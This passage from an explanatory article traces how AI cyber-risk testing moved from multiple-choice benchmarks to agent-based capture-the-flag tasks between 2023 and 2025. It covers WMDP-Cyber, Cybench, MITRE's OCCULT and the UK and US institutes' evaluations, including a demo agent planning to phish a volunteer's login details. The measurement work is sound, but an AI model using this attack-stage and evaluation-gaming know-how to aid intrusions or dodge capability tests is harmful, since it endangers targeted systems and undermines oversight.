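# Cyber knowledge benchmarks for AI and the move to hands-on testing, 2023 to 2025

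## What the two kinds of test measure and when a test stops being informative

Large language models can write and run computer code, and the skill that helps a company find a flaw in its own software can also help an intruder exploit it. Developers and several governments therefore test how much a model could contribute to a cyberattack, often before its release. They use two broad kinds of test. A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually multiple-choice, that measures what a model can state. A hands-on test scores what the model achieves over many steps in a working computer environment.

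Between 2023 and 2025, testers came to rely less on knowledge questions and more on hands-on tasks. The usual explanation is that the leading models scored so close to the practical maximum on the question sets that the scores no longer distinguished them.

### A question and a task

A knowledge question about web servers might ask which request a browser sends to fetch a page, with GET, POST, PUT and DELETE as the choices. A model that picks GET scores a point. Such questions are cheap to run, easy to repeat and the same for every model. The best-known cyber set of this kind is WMDP-Cyber, part of a collection of expert-written questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge.

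In a hands-on task on the same subject, the model gets a web address and is told that a secret string is there. It has to send the request, read the response, notice the string (or notice that the page only links to another page) and submit the string. Knowing that GET is the right request helps, but the model also has to write the command correctly and recover if the first attempt returns an error.

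### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, the scaffold, that turns its text into commands and feeds back the results. Model and scaffold together make an agent. US AISI and UK AISI, the AI Safety Institutes that the American and British governments set up to test advanced models, described their version in November 2024, in a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. The loop runs as follows:

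1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. It contains the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the results of every step so far.
2. The model replies with some reasoning about the situation and ends with a proposal for the next action.
3. The scaffold converts the proposal into a command and runs it inside a container, an isolated Linux system.
4. The command's output goes into the record, and the loop returns to the first step.
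5. At some point the model calls a submission tool, and a program checks the answer. If it never does, the attempt ends when the budget of steps runs out.

The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For cyber tasks, the institutes added Ghidra, which translates compiled software back into readable code.

A hands-on score depends on the test setup as well as the model. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt on its cyber tasks. When it counted only the tasks solved within 15 messages, every agent's success rate dropped significantly, but cutting the limit from 100 to 50 lowered the newest Claude model's rate by less than 1%. Performance also rose when UK AISI fixed two faults in its own scaffold. A failed attempt may therefore reflect a poor tool or a low message limit, so the score is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do. This problem affects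 multiple-choice tests much less.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and Cybench

Most hands-on cyber tests borrow the format of the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security exercise that human teams have long used for training and competition. The player must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden text string, the flag. The flag is usually random, so guessing it is practically impossible. A program can score the attempt by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. Designers can set the difficulty anywhere from a beginner's puzzle to a long chain of operations.

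The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the format's known weaknesses in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The agent is told there is a flag to find, while a real attacker faces a much vaguer situation. Competitors often publish their solutions, so the answer may be in a model's training data. Developers also build different scaffolds, which makes their results hard to compare. UK AISI dealt with the training-data problem by combining 15 public challenges with 32 that its staff and outside experts wrote privately.

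Testers often report results as Pass@N, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in N attempts. They reason that a user who can easily check for success will try again after a failure. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt would average 10% on Pass@1 and about 65% on Pass@10, so scores with different values of N are not directly comparable.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the agent must carry out an attack in many linked steps. This is closer to a real intrusion than a single CTF is, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that ranges may lack the human defenders a real network would have.

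*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the public CTF collection that appears most often in developers' reports. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. Nearly half date from after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the tested models, which limits the chance that a model had seen the solutions. Each task comes with a description, starter files and, where needed, a separate server to attack. The agent scores 1 for submitting the correct flag and 0 otherwise.

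Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that nearly solves a task gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke tasks into subtasks, short questions that lead towards the flag, and recorded three results. Unguided performance counts flags found without help, subtask-guided performance counts flags found after the agent has worked through the questions, and subtask performance is the fraction of the questions answered correctly.

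Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team in the competition took to solve it. Earlier collections relied on the points that organisers assign to a challenge before anyone has tried it. First-solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and at launch they predicted the models' results well. Without guidance, agents had some success on 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes and on none above that.

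First-solve time is still a rough measure of difficulty. It reflects only the fastest team in a competition, and the competitions Zhang and colleagues list ranged from just over 500 teams to 4,493. US AISI noted that one of the four competitions recorded the time only for its top eight teams, so equal times from different events may not mean equal difficulty. In US AISI's own runs, tasks with shorter first-solve times were not always easier for models. On two tasks with a first-solve time of nine minutes, only one of four models ever succeeded, and then in one attempt out of ten. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a 20-minute first-solve time on every attempt.

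### Saturation and its arithmetic

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation, which better models may later end.

The usable range of a multiple-choice test is narrower than 0 to 100% because guessing earns points. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 62.5%.

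Faulty answer keys lower the score a flawless model can reach. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of the widely used general knowledge test MMLU, reports errors in 6.49% of questions. If a flawless model lost a point on every one of them, it would score about 93.5%. Its actual score could be higher, because some of the faulty questions are merely unclear and a good model may still choose the keyed answer. A model that reproduces wrong keys may well have memorised them.

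Chance matters as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to that draw, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and for the difference between two models it is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$.

Suppose model A answers 94 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 97. Their standard errors are about 2.4 and 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.9. The 3-point gap is therefore about one standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.7 to +8.7 points. B makes half as many mistakes as A, which could be a substantial improvement, but 100 questions are too few to tell whether it is real. By the same formula, establishing a 3-point gap at these levels would take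 about 365 questions.

That calculation slightly overstates the error when both models answer the same questions, since they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which reduces the error, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point with two models that take an identical exam. But even if all three of B's mistakes were on questions that A also missed, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so the 3-point gap would still be less than the conventional 1.96 standard errors. A third model could not show a clear lead over B either, because even a perfect score would be only 3 points above B's 97%, and the same arithmetic applies.

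Akhtar and colleagues measure how saturated such a test is with the index $\exp(-(\Delta/SE)^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and $SE$ is the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean strong saturation. If A and B held those two places, the index would be 0.35 with the ordinary standard error and 0.90 with their preferred version, which deliberately discounts large test sets. When they changed that discount, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though the ranking barely changed. Saturation is a matter of degree, so a claim that a benchmark has saturated is worth checking against the scores.

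Nearly half of 60 text benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. Multiple-choice and other closed formats mattered less than many people assume, although age differences between the groups make the comparison less clear. This fits poorly with the idea that question sets stop being informative because of their format. It also gives no reason to expect that hands-on tests will stay informative.

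Hands-on tests are not especially precise either. Cybench has 40 tasks, and US AISI's average success rates on it for four models in 2024 were between 19% and 26.5%, with standard errors of 5 to 7 percentage points. The leading models were therefore hard to tell apart. But roughly three-quarters of the attempts failed, so a better model had plenty of room to score higher. By Akhtar and colleagues' definitions, this is at most stagnation.

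### From a score to a conclusion about risk

Testers judge risk by comparing a model's score with a human level or a risk threshold, and then publish their judgment. Companies usually publish theirs in the system card or model card that accompanies a release.

UK AISI relates AI success rates to human ability by having its experts rate each task by the skill a person would need. The scale runs from technical non-expert through apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert to two levels of nation-state capability.

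Developers set risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and reaching one triggers added safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, covers a model that automates either complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' thresholds reflect some version of two concerns: that a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it carries out whole attacks on its own.

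The last step involves a lot of discretion. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise the frameworks for leaving words such as "meaningful" and "material" undefined, and for comparing new models with earlier models rather than with what people can do without AI. They also argue that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that companies should weigh several kinds of evidence together, but says the right combination remains unclear. The two institutes warned readers not to take their results as a sign that a system was safe, or unsafe, to release.

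A saturated test no longer gives a useful comparison. If human experts score 90% on a question set and successive models score 94% and 97%, both results lead to the same finding, "above expert level", and the second adds almost nothing. The newer model may be far more dangerous or hardly different, and the tester needs another way to find out.

Even a question set with plenty of headroom has a second problem, which is that it tests knowledge, while the thresholds concern what a model can do or help someone do. US AISI addressed both problems in the biology part of the joint report. Models already performed at or near expert level on many biology knowledge benchmarks, so small further gains were little evidence of capability or risk. Multiple-choice tests remained useful as a first indication, particularly where they exposed large gaps in knowledge compared with trained experts, but once a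 model matched the experts, testers needed other methods. The same reasoning applies to cyber. A poor score on basic questions is decent evidence that a model would be of limited help to an attacker, but an excellent score doesn't show whether it could carry out any part of an attack.

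## Multiple-choice cyber question sets and the scores models reached on them

Some cyber question sets saturated, but it is doubtful that all of them did. On one set of 80 general security questions, GPT-5 answered only two more correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model more than two years older. WMDP-Cyber, whose questions are closer to an attacker's work, still left a good deal of room for improvement in August 2025, when xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reported a score of 79%.

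### General security knowledge

The oldest set is part of MMLU, the general knowledge test from 2020. Its 100 computer security questions range from what a web proxy does to details of cryptography. SecQA followed in 2023 and CyberMetric in 2024. Language models wrote the questions for both, working from textbooks and technical documents. CyberMetric's sources included research papers and standards from the US agency NIST, and human experts approved its content.

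CTIBench (2024) covers a narrower subject, cyber threat intelligence, which is the work of finding out who is attacking and how. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes individual CTIBench questions with the answers of five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. One question asks which of four ID numbers belongs to the technique "System Information Discovery" in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A skilled intruder could easily get that wrong. On another question, all five models chose the same option and were marked wrong. They may share a misconception, or the answer key may be faulty.

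Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (*CyberCertBench*, 2026) describe general question sets of this kind as often saturated. They tested 45 models on two such sets, MMLU's computer security questions and the 80-question version of CyberMetric. Each model saw five worked examples before each question and earned a point only for an exactly correct answer.

Of the 45 models tested on CyberMetric's 80 questions, 38 scored above 90% and 26 scored at least 95%. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, got every question right. GPT-5 scored 97.5%, the same as Qwen2.5 7B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out before CyberMetric, scored 95%, so the questions can never have been very useful for assessing the best models.

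MMLU's computer security questions remained a useful test for longer. GPT-4 scored 84.5% on them in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the comparison by Keppler and colleagues, only Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, passed 90%, both with 91%. The six best models all scored between 88% and 91%. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the six means very little.

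The highest achievable score may not be far above 91% if the answer key for this subject has the same error rate as MMLU as a whole. The rate in one subject could differ a lot from the average, though.

Keppler and colleagues also sorted each set's questions into three equal groups by difficulty. On both sets, even smaller models answered nearly all the easy and medium questions correctly, so about two-thirds of each test is almost useless for telling current models apart. CyberMetric had too few hard questions for the grouping to be meaningful.

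They name SecQA as another example of saturation but ran neither it nor CTIBench. Their evidence therefore covers two question sets, and the newest models in it date from autumn 2025.

### WMDP-Cyber

WMDP-Cyber is about twenty times the size of MMLU's computer security section. Its first release had 2,225 questions, and a revision cut that to 1,987, mostly by removing questions about reading code. Academics and technical consultants wrote the four-option questions, starting from a model of how a cyberattack proceeds, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

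More than 60% of the questions concern finding weaknesses in a target and preparing to exploit them. The designers concentrated on this stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack for humans and because language models handle large amounts of unstructured data well. Another 272 questions cover exploitation, 182 cover keeping control of a compromised machine, 20 cover reconnaissance and 271 test background knowledge.

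The designers left out the most dangerous knowledge because a public list of it would help attackers. The questions cover topics such as reverse engineering, which are more specialized than knowing that ransomware is a kind of malware but less hazardous than knowing how to attack a power grid. The designers reasoned that a model without this intermediate knowledge probably can't help much with the most dangerous tasks.

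The score is a proxy, and its quality depends on the questions. In a 2026 check of 128 sampled WMDP-Cyber questions, 20 (about 16%) were judged not dangerous. If the sample was random, the true share could be roughly 10% to 23%. The figure is not very surprising, since background questions alone make up 14% of the set, though the questions judged not dangerous may be different ones.

A side result in *The WMDP Benchmark* also suggests that WMDP-Cyber overlaps heavily with ordinary security knowledge. The paper introduces a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model and tests it on three open-weight models. Their WMDP-Cyber scores fell to between 28% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on MMLU's computer security questions also fell, from 84% to 46% for Yi-34B and from 80% to 58% for Mixtral 8x7B, while college computer science scores changed by at most 6 points.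 Either the two security sets test much of the same knowledge, or the method was too crude to separate hazardous from ordinary security knowledge.

When WMDP-Cyber launched, GPT-4 scored 55.3% on it, Mixtral 8x7B 52.0%, Yi-34B 49.7% and Zephyr-7B 44.0%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, GPT-4 knew about 40% of the answers, and xAI's score of 79% corresponds to knowing about 72%. That is a large improvement in about a year and a half, though xAI's model still lacked more than a quarter of the answers.

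The set's size also makes its scores more precise. At these levels, a score on 1,987 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 4-point gap between two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

WMDP-Cyber still had room for higher scores while testers were moving to hands-on tasks. It may no longer be informative, because models have improved a great deal since August 2025 and the best of them may now score well above 79%.

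### OCCULT's questions and simulated operations

In February 2025, Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE published OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), a framework that combines multiple-choice questions with simulated operations. Work began in spring 2024, according to *MITRE*, an Infosecurity Magazine article based on a talk by two of the developers. They wanted to measure how autonomous agents behave as well as how capable models are.

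*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey that covers OCCULT, reports the MITRE team's complaint that capture-the-flag exercises, a type of hands-on test, are all-or-nothing and simplistic and miss much of the threat to modern infrastructure. Part of MITRE's remedy was a new multiple-choice test, so testers did not simply replace questions with tasks.

OCCULT is mainly a method for designing tests. As Cybersecurity News describes it, the framework distinguishes three roles for the model:

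- a knowledge assistant to a human operator
- a partner that works with other tools, such as MITRE's Caldera platform
- an operator acting on its own

It also distinguishes the kinds of reasoning a test demands, including planning, making sense of the environment and trying again after an action. Each score therefore comes with a description of the use it relates to, which helps because a strong result for a model as a knowledge assistant is no evidence of how well it performs when acting alone.

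MITRE built three example benchmarks. The multiple-choice one is the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL). Its short version has 30 scenario-based questions covering 44 ATT&CK techniques. Details such as IP addresses and usernames change at random, so a model can't succeed just by recalling the exact question.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released the month before, answered all 30 correctly. Mixtral 8x22B scored 60%. On a 183-question version, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8%, according to GBHackers (2025), which works out to 168 correct answers. A model that gets 91.8% of such questions right would answer 30 in a row correctly about one time in 13, so the perfect score may be partly luck, or the short version may be easier.

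MITRE had models act as attackers in CyberLayer, its simulation environment for offensive cyber operations. It reported that Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral families performed markedly better than earlier models in these simulations.

The MITRE team concluded from its TACTL and CyberLayer results that the risk of AI being used to scale up realistic cyber threats had recently grown significantly. The TACTL result means that anyone able to run DeepSeek-R1 has a good reference source on attack techniques, but it does not show that the model could carry out any of them. The CyberLayer result is relevant to carrying out attacks, but it concerns other models, and a model can improve on weak predecessors and still be far from competent.

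TACTL also left little room for higher scores from the start. DeepSeek-R1 answered 12 more of 30 questions correctly than Mixtral 8x22B, a difference well beyond chance. But DeepSeek-R1 got every question right on the short version and missed 15 on the long version.

### The scores side by side

The table lists an early reference score for each question set and the best score found from 2025 or 2026. For MMLU and CyberMetric, the early score comes from an older model and was not the best result at launch.

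| Set | Published | Questions | Early score | Best score, 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU computer security | 2020 | 100 | 84.5%, GPT-4 (*The WMDP Benchmark*) | 91.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B (Keppler and colleagues) |
| CyberMetric, short version | 2024 | 80 | 95.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo (Keppler and colleagues) | 100%, Llama 3.1 405B (Keppler and colleagues) |
| WMDP-Cyber | March 2024 | 1,987 | 55.3%, GPT-4, at launch (*The WMDP Benchmark*) | 79%, xAI, August 2025 |
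| OCCULT's TACTL, short version | February 2025 | 30 | 60%, Mixtral 8x22B, at launch (Cybersecurity News) | 100%, DeepSeek-R1, at launch (Cybersecurity News) |
| OCCULT's TACTL, long version | February 2025 | 183 | 91.8%, DeepSeek-R1, at launch (GBHackers) | the launch score |

SecQA and CTIBench have no row because the evidence on them consists of a general remark about saturation and a few sample questions.

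The four sets with top scores above 90% have between 30 and 183 questions, while WMDP-Cyber, the only one with a top score below 90%, has nearly 2,000. Having more questions does not make them harder, so the link between size and score is probably a coincidence of the sets' subjects and how they were built. But scores on smaller sets are less precise, so the saturated sets were also the least precise from the start.

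The case for saturation is much stronger for WMDP's biology questions than for its cyber questions, but statements that "WMDP is saturated" often don't distinguish between its three parts. When the benchmark launched, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cyber. *The WMDP Benchmark* concludes only that models of the time did well on "some aspects" of the collection. The US and UK institutes' remark about expert-level scores on knowledge benchmarks also concerned biology. Keppler and colleagues mention WMDP shortly before their remark about saturation, but they publish no scores for it.

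### Why critics call the sets uninformative

Near-perfect scores are only one of the objections, and the others would apply to a set with plenty of headroom.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers raised the problem of memorisation in a framework for evaluating AI cyberattack capabilities. If a question and its answer are in a model's training data, a correct answer may show little more than recall. *The WMDP Benchmark* had acknowledged this problem a year earlier, particularly for biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that models had probably been trained on. The cyber sets are also at risk, because CyberMetric draws on published standards and anyone can download WMDP-Cyber and use it as training data.

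It is hard to say how much memorisation inflates the scores. TACTL varies the details in its questions to guard against recall of exact wording, and DeepSeek-R1 still got full marks on the short version, so exact recall is an unlikely explanation for that score. A model could still have learned the general form of a typical question and its answer. Memorisation matters a great deal if the tester wants to use the score as a sign of reasoning ability, but it matters less for a test of knowledge, because an attacker who asks a model for a fact doesn't care whether the model memorised it.

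Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that multiple-choice sets such as WMDP, CyberMetric and SecQA offer limited insight, because scores are sensitive to prompt format and the questions match real settings poorly. They make this point in their review of earlier work, where they cite other researchers' papers on prompt format but don't test its effect themselves.

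There is some sign of this effect in the published scores. Mixtral 8x7B scored 80% on MMLU's computer security questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which gave no worked examples and took the answer letter the model rated most probable, and 77% in Keppler and colleagues' five-example format. If both teams ran the same version of the model, the 3-point difference came from the procedure alone. The six best models on this set are also only 3 points apart, so comparing scores from different papers could easily give the wrong ranking.

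The same paper has evidence that hands-on tests are at least as sensitive to their setup. Wei and colleagues gave an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B 8 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, to make more attempts, take more steps or revise its own instructions. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges written for high school students, its success rate rose by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. Part of that gain comes from Pass@N scoring. Even so, the few points of variation from prompt format look small by comparison, so format sensitivity is a weak reason to prefer hands-on tests.

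The more serious criticism is that multiple-choice questions match real settings poorly, which better wording, secret questions or a larger set would not fix. The WMDP Benchmark acknowledges that a high score does not necessarily make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. It also notes that multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model would give a user that knowledge in a helpful form at the right moment in an attack.

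### What the sets still do well

Keppler and colleagues credit multiple-choice sets with being measurable and scalable, and their study illustrates both. They put 617 questions to each of 45 models, and a program could mark the almost 28,000 answers. US AISI's runs on Cybench allowed 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks and 100 messages per attempt, so testing a single model could take up to 40,000 messages, and every task needed a working environment. A university group can run the multiple-choice test but may struggle to run Cybench at this scale.

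The other practical advantage of multiple-choice tests is repeatability. The MITRE team describes its aim as "rigorous and repeatable evaluations" in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*. Comparisons between models depend on a shared prompt format, as the Mixtral scores show, but keeping a prompt the same is much easier than keeping a scaffold, a set of tools and a message limit the same.

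Two thousand questions across the stages of an attack also cover far more of the subject than hands-on evaluations, though each goes into much less depth. The hands-on evaluations that developers were running in early 2024 were private, manual and built around a few routes to harm. The WMDP paper argued that a poor result on those routes gives little assurance about the others. It suggested using a high score on its questions as a trigger for closer examination, such as testing by human experts. This is a sensible use for a test that is easy to run, and it does not require the score to separate the best models from each other.

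Question sets can measure changes in weak models that a hands-on test would miss. For example, when researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model would probably have solved few or none of Cybench's tasks even before the removal, so its score there would have had little or no room to fall.

Developers kept using question sets alongside hands-on tests for some of these reasons. For example, Amazon tested its Nova Premier model on both a pool of public cyber question sets and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

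Keppler and colleagues tried to address saturation with harder questions. They collected 437 questions in the style of professional certification exams from public websites and had experts check the answers. They used 80%, the usual pass mark for such exams, as the human benchmark. This is the minimum for a certified professional, not a measured human score, so a model that scores 80% has only reached entry level for the certificate.

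On the 200 questions about Cisco networking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5%. On the 53 questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81.1%. Its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 73.6%, only four fewer correct answers. No model came close to passing the 141 questions about products from the security company Fortinet, where the best score was 62.4%.

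They then made a harder edition by discarding every question that at least two of three small models could answer. This removed about half of the questions. Ministral 3B fell from 62% to 18%, as expected for one of the three models used as a filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less. The harder edition therefore widens the gap between strong and weak models, but it helps less in telling the strongest models apart.

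These results show that a multiple-choice test could still leave models room to improve in 2025, in line with what Akhtar and colleagues found about format. But the difficulty has little to do with attacks. The hard Fortinet questions cover things like which routing rule takes precedence in one company's product, so a model's score on them doesn't show whether it could break into a poorly defended network.

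## The UK and US government institutes, 2023 to 2024

The two government institutes rarely used cyber question sets in their published tests. UK AISI's first technical results, released in May 2024, used capture-the-flag challenges to test cyber skills, as did its joint tests with US AISI later that year. The institutes used question sets for chemistry and biology, where models were already answering about as well as specialists.

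The UK institute began its cyber testing in 2023 with chat-based probing, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then built simulations of multi-step attacks. It says it made the tests harder "to keep pace with AI progress". This history comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April 2026 under its new name, the AI Security Institute.

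That explanation fits the second move better than the first. According to the institute, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, so capture-the-flag challenges were hard for them from the start. UK AISI's 2024 publications suggest other reasons for testing models on tasks.

### Expert judgement and the plan of February 2024

The British government launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Before the summit, its staff worked with the security company Trail of Bits to study whether language models make a cyberattack easier for a novice. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the method. Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or copying data out of a network. Its experts then scored the model's performance on each task against an expert's.

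The scores rested on the experts' judgement, and the study had no comparison group of people working without a model. It therefore measured how good the model's help looked to a professional, but not how much more a beginner could do with it. UK AISI concluded only that there may be a limited number of tasks on which the models then in use could make a novice more capable or faster. In the example it published, a model wrote a convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, which might help someone spread disinformation but has little to do with breaking into computers.

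The summit also featured a demonstration by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. METR told an agent only to obtain the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately in one run and drafted a message, but failed to finish setting up the email account and fake website that the plan required. AISI said that agents at the time regularly got stuck and failed to complete chains of actions. It stressed that the summit material was meant to illustrate the risks to policymakers and was not robust research. A single demonstration is weak evidence, but agents in the institute's later tests also planned well and then failed to carry out their plans.

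In February 2024 the institute set out four techniques:

- question sets, which it called "broad but shallow" tools for a first indication of what a model can do
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model to probe its abilities and break its safeguards
- human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and with existing tools such as web search
- agent evaluations, for systems that plan ahead, use tools and act with some independence

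Question sets and hands-on tests were thus part of the same plan from the beginning, and the question sets helped decide where to look more closely. UK AISI said it tested agents because more autonomy brings more potential for harm. It did not claim that question sets had become too easy for models, and its own example suggested otherwise. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, which left plenty of room for improvement.

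### The May 2024 update

UK AISI (2024) published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five publicly available language models, which it identified by colour instead of name.

The institute saw two ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack, by telling a user how to exploit a weakness or by attacking a system without human oversight. The stated goal of the tests was to study whether current models could perform basic operations used in attacks.

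Each model attempted three groups of capture-the-flag challenges:

| Group | Challenges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| School level | 83 | public, from picoCTF |
| University level | 12 | public, from the CSAW competition |
| Private | 10 | written by experts for the institute |

The scores are Pass@3, meaning a model had three attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and file editing. For the harder challenges, the institute used a second scaffold with the kind of specialist software that human players have.

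The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. At university level, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest category overall.

The private challenges were a check for leaked solutions. Models did about as well on them as on the public ones, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain its results. Ten challenges are too few to settle this, though. A model with a long-run success rate of 55% on such challenges will usually solve between three and eight out of ten, so a moderate advantage from memorised solutions could easily go unnoticed.

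The same five models looked much stronger in chemistry and biology. UK AISI asked them more than 600 questions, written privately by experts, on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and laboratory automation. The models wrote out their answers, so they could not gain points by guessing among options, and another language model marked the results. The human comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as these experts. One gave incomplete answers more often, and another was marginally weaker.

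Matching the experts was a real achievement because they could look things up. However, in three of the four areas only two or three experts answered each question, so the comparison relied on little human data. The automatic marker rarely accepted an answer that a human marker had rejected, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.8 between human markers. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

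The two groups of tests differ in subject as well as format, so the two results together don't prove that models know a lot but can do little. The update has no cyber knowledge questions that would separate the effect of subject from that of format. The nearest substitute is WMDP-Cyber, released two months earlier, on which GPT-4 scored 55.3%. If the five models were of similar strength to GPT-4, their knowledge of cyber topics may also have been some way below expert level.

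The institute's tests of general software work give better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because they exposed errors that a question about how to approach a task would have missed. Two of the models completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take an expert engineer less than an hour. No model completed any of the longer tasks, which could take a human four to 20 hours. On the short tasks, the models often made small errors, such as mistakes in code syntax. On the long tasks, they produced good initial plans but tested their solutions too little or failed to correct early mistakes.

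UK AISI said that its chemistry and biology tests "were focused on knowledge retrieval" and that it now wanted to assess longer scientific planning and execution. It was developing tasks in both fields that were structured like capture-the-flag challenges. It already used hands-on tasks for cyber and was extending the format to chemistry and biology, where models matched experts on questions. This differs from the usual account, in which saturated question sets pushed cyber testers towards hands-on tasks. For cyber, the institute planned longer tasks in realistic scenarios and separate tests of skills such as analysing network traffic and finding weaknesses in code.

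### Why the institute wanted to test agents

The institute's chair explained the interest in agents on the same day, in UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). Many worries at the time were about models that supply sensitive knowledge, "like a more advanced, uncensored version of search". If the next generation of models could act as capable agents, the kind of risk might change, because malicious users could carry out actions previously beyond their speed, scale or competence. The evaluation teams were therefore building tasks to track how far a system could help carry out an attack from start to finish.

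This argument rests on a forecast about future models, and it would justify hands-on cyber tests even if no model had ever scored well on a cyber question set. The chair made the forecast tentatively, under the heading "What's next? Maybe agents". The institute's tests that April had found agents to be weak, so it was building its hands-on tests before agents were good at the tasks the tests would measure.

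UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, also gives practical reasons for using capture-the-flag challenges. They can cover many skills and levels of difficulty, and the flag makes scoring automatic. The institute used question sets to find out whether a model could give a user instructions, solve problems for them and coach them. It preferred open-ended questions to multiple choice because they give a fuller picture of what a model can do, though it is hard to write them with one clear answer and a marking guide that a language model can apply.

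By then UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days, and a new model might go no further. A worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, including attempts to get better performance out of the model and some expert red-teaming. The top tier can take several weeks and may include human uplift studies.

Hands-on tests count as automated tests in this scheme, so the institute's warning that automated tests alone cannot support strong claims applies to capture-the-flag scores as much as to scores on questions. AISI ran automated tests hoping they would indicate the results of red-teaming and uplift studies, but it listed how well they do so as an open question. It had also found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area doesn't show how much a model would help in another.

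UK AISI continued to use question sets. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models. It describes automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model for "a quick read on its capabilities". It also says that the institute could not publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. UK AISI may therefore have run cyber question sets that it never made public. If models saturated them, that could have influenced the institute's choices without appearing in its published reasons.

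### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 the two institutes had access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release on 22 October. They ran separate tests and compared the model with the original version from June and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They published a joint report in November.

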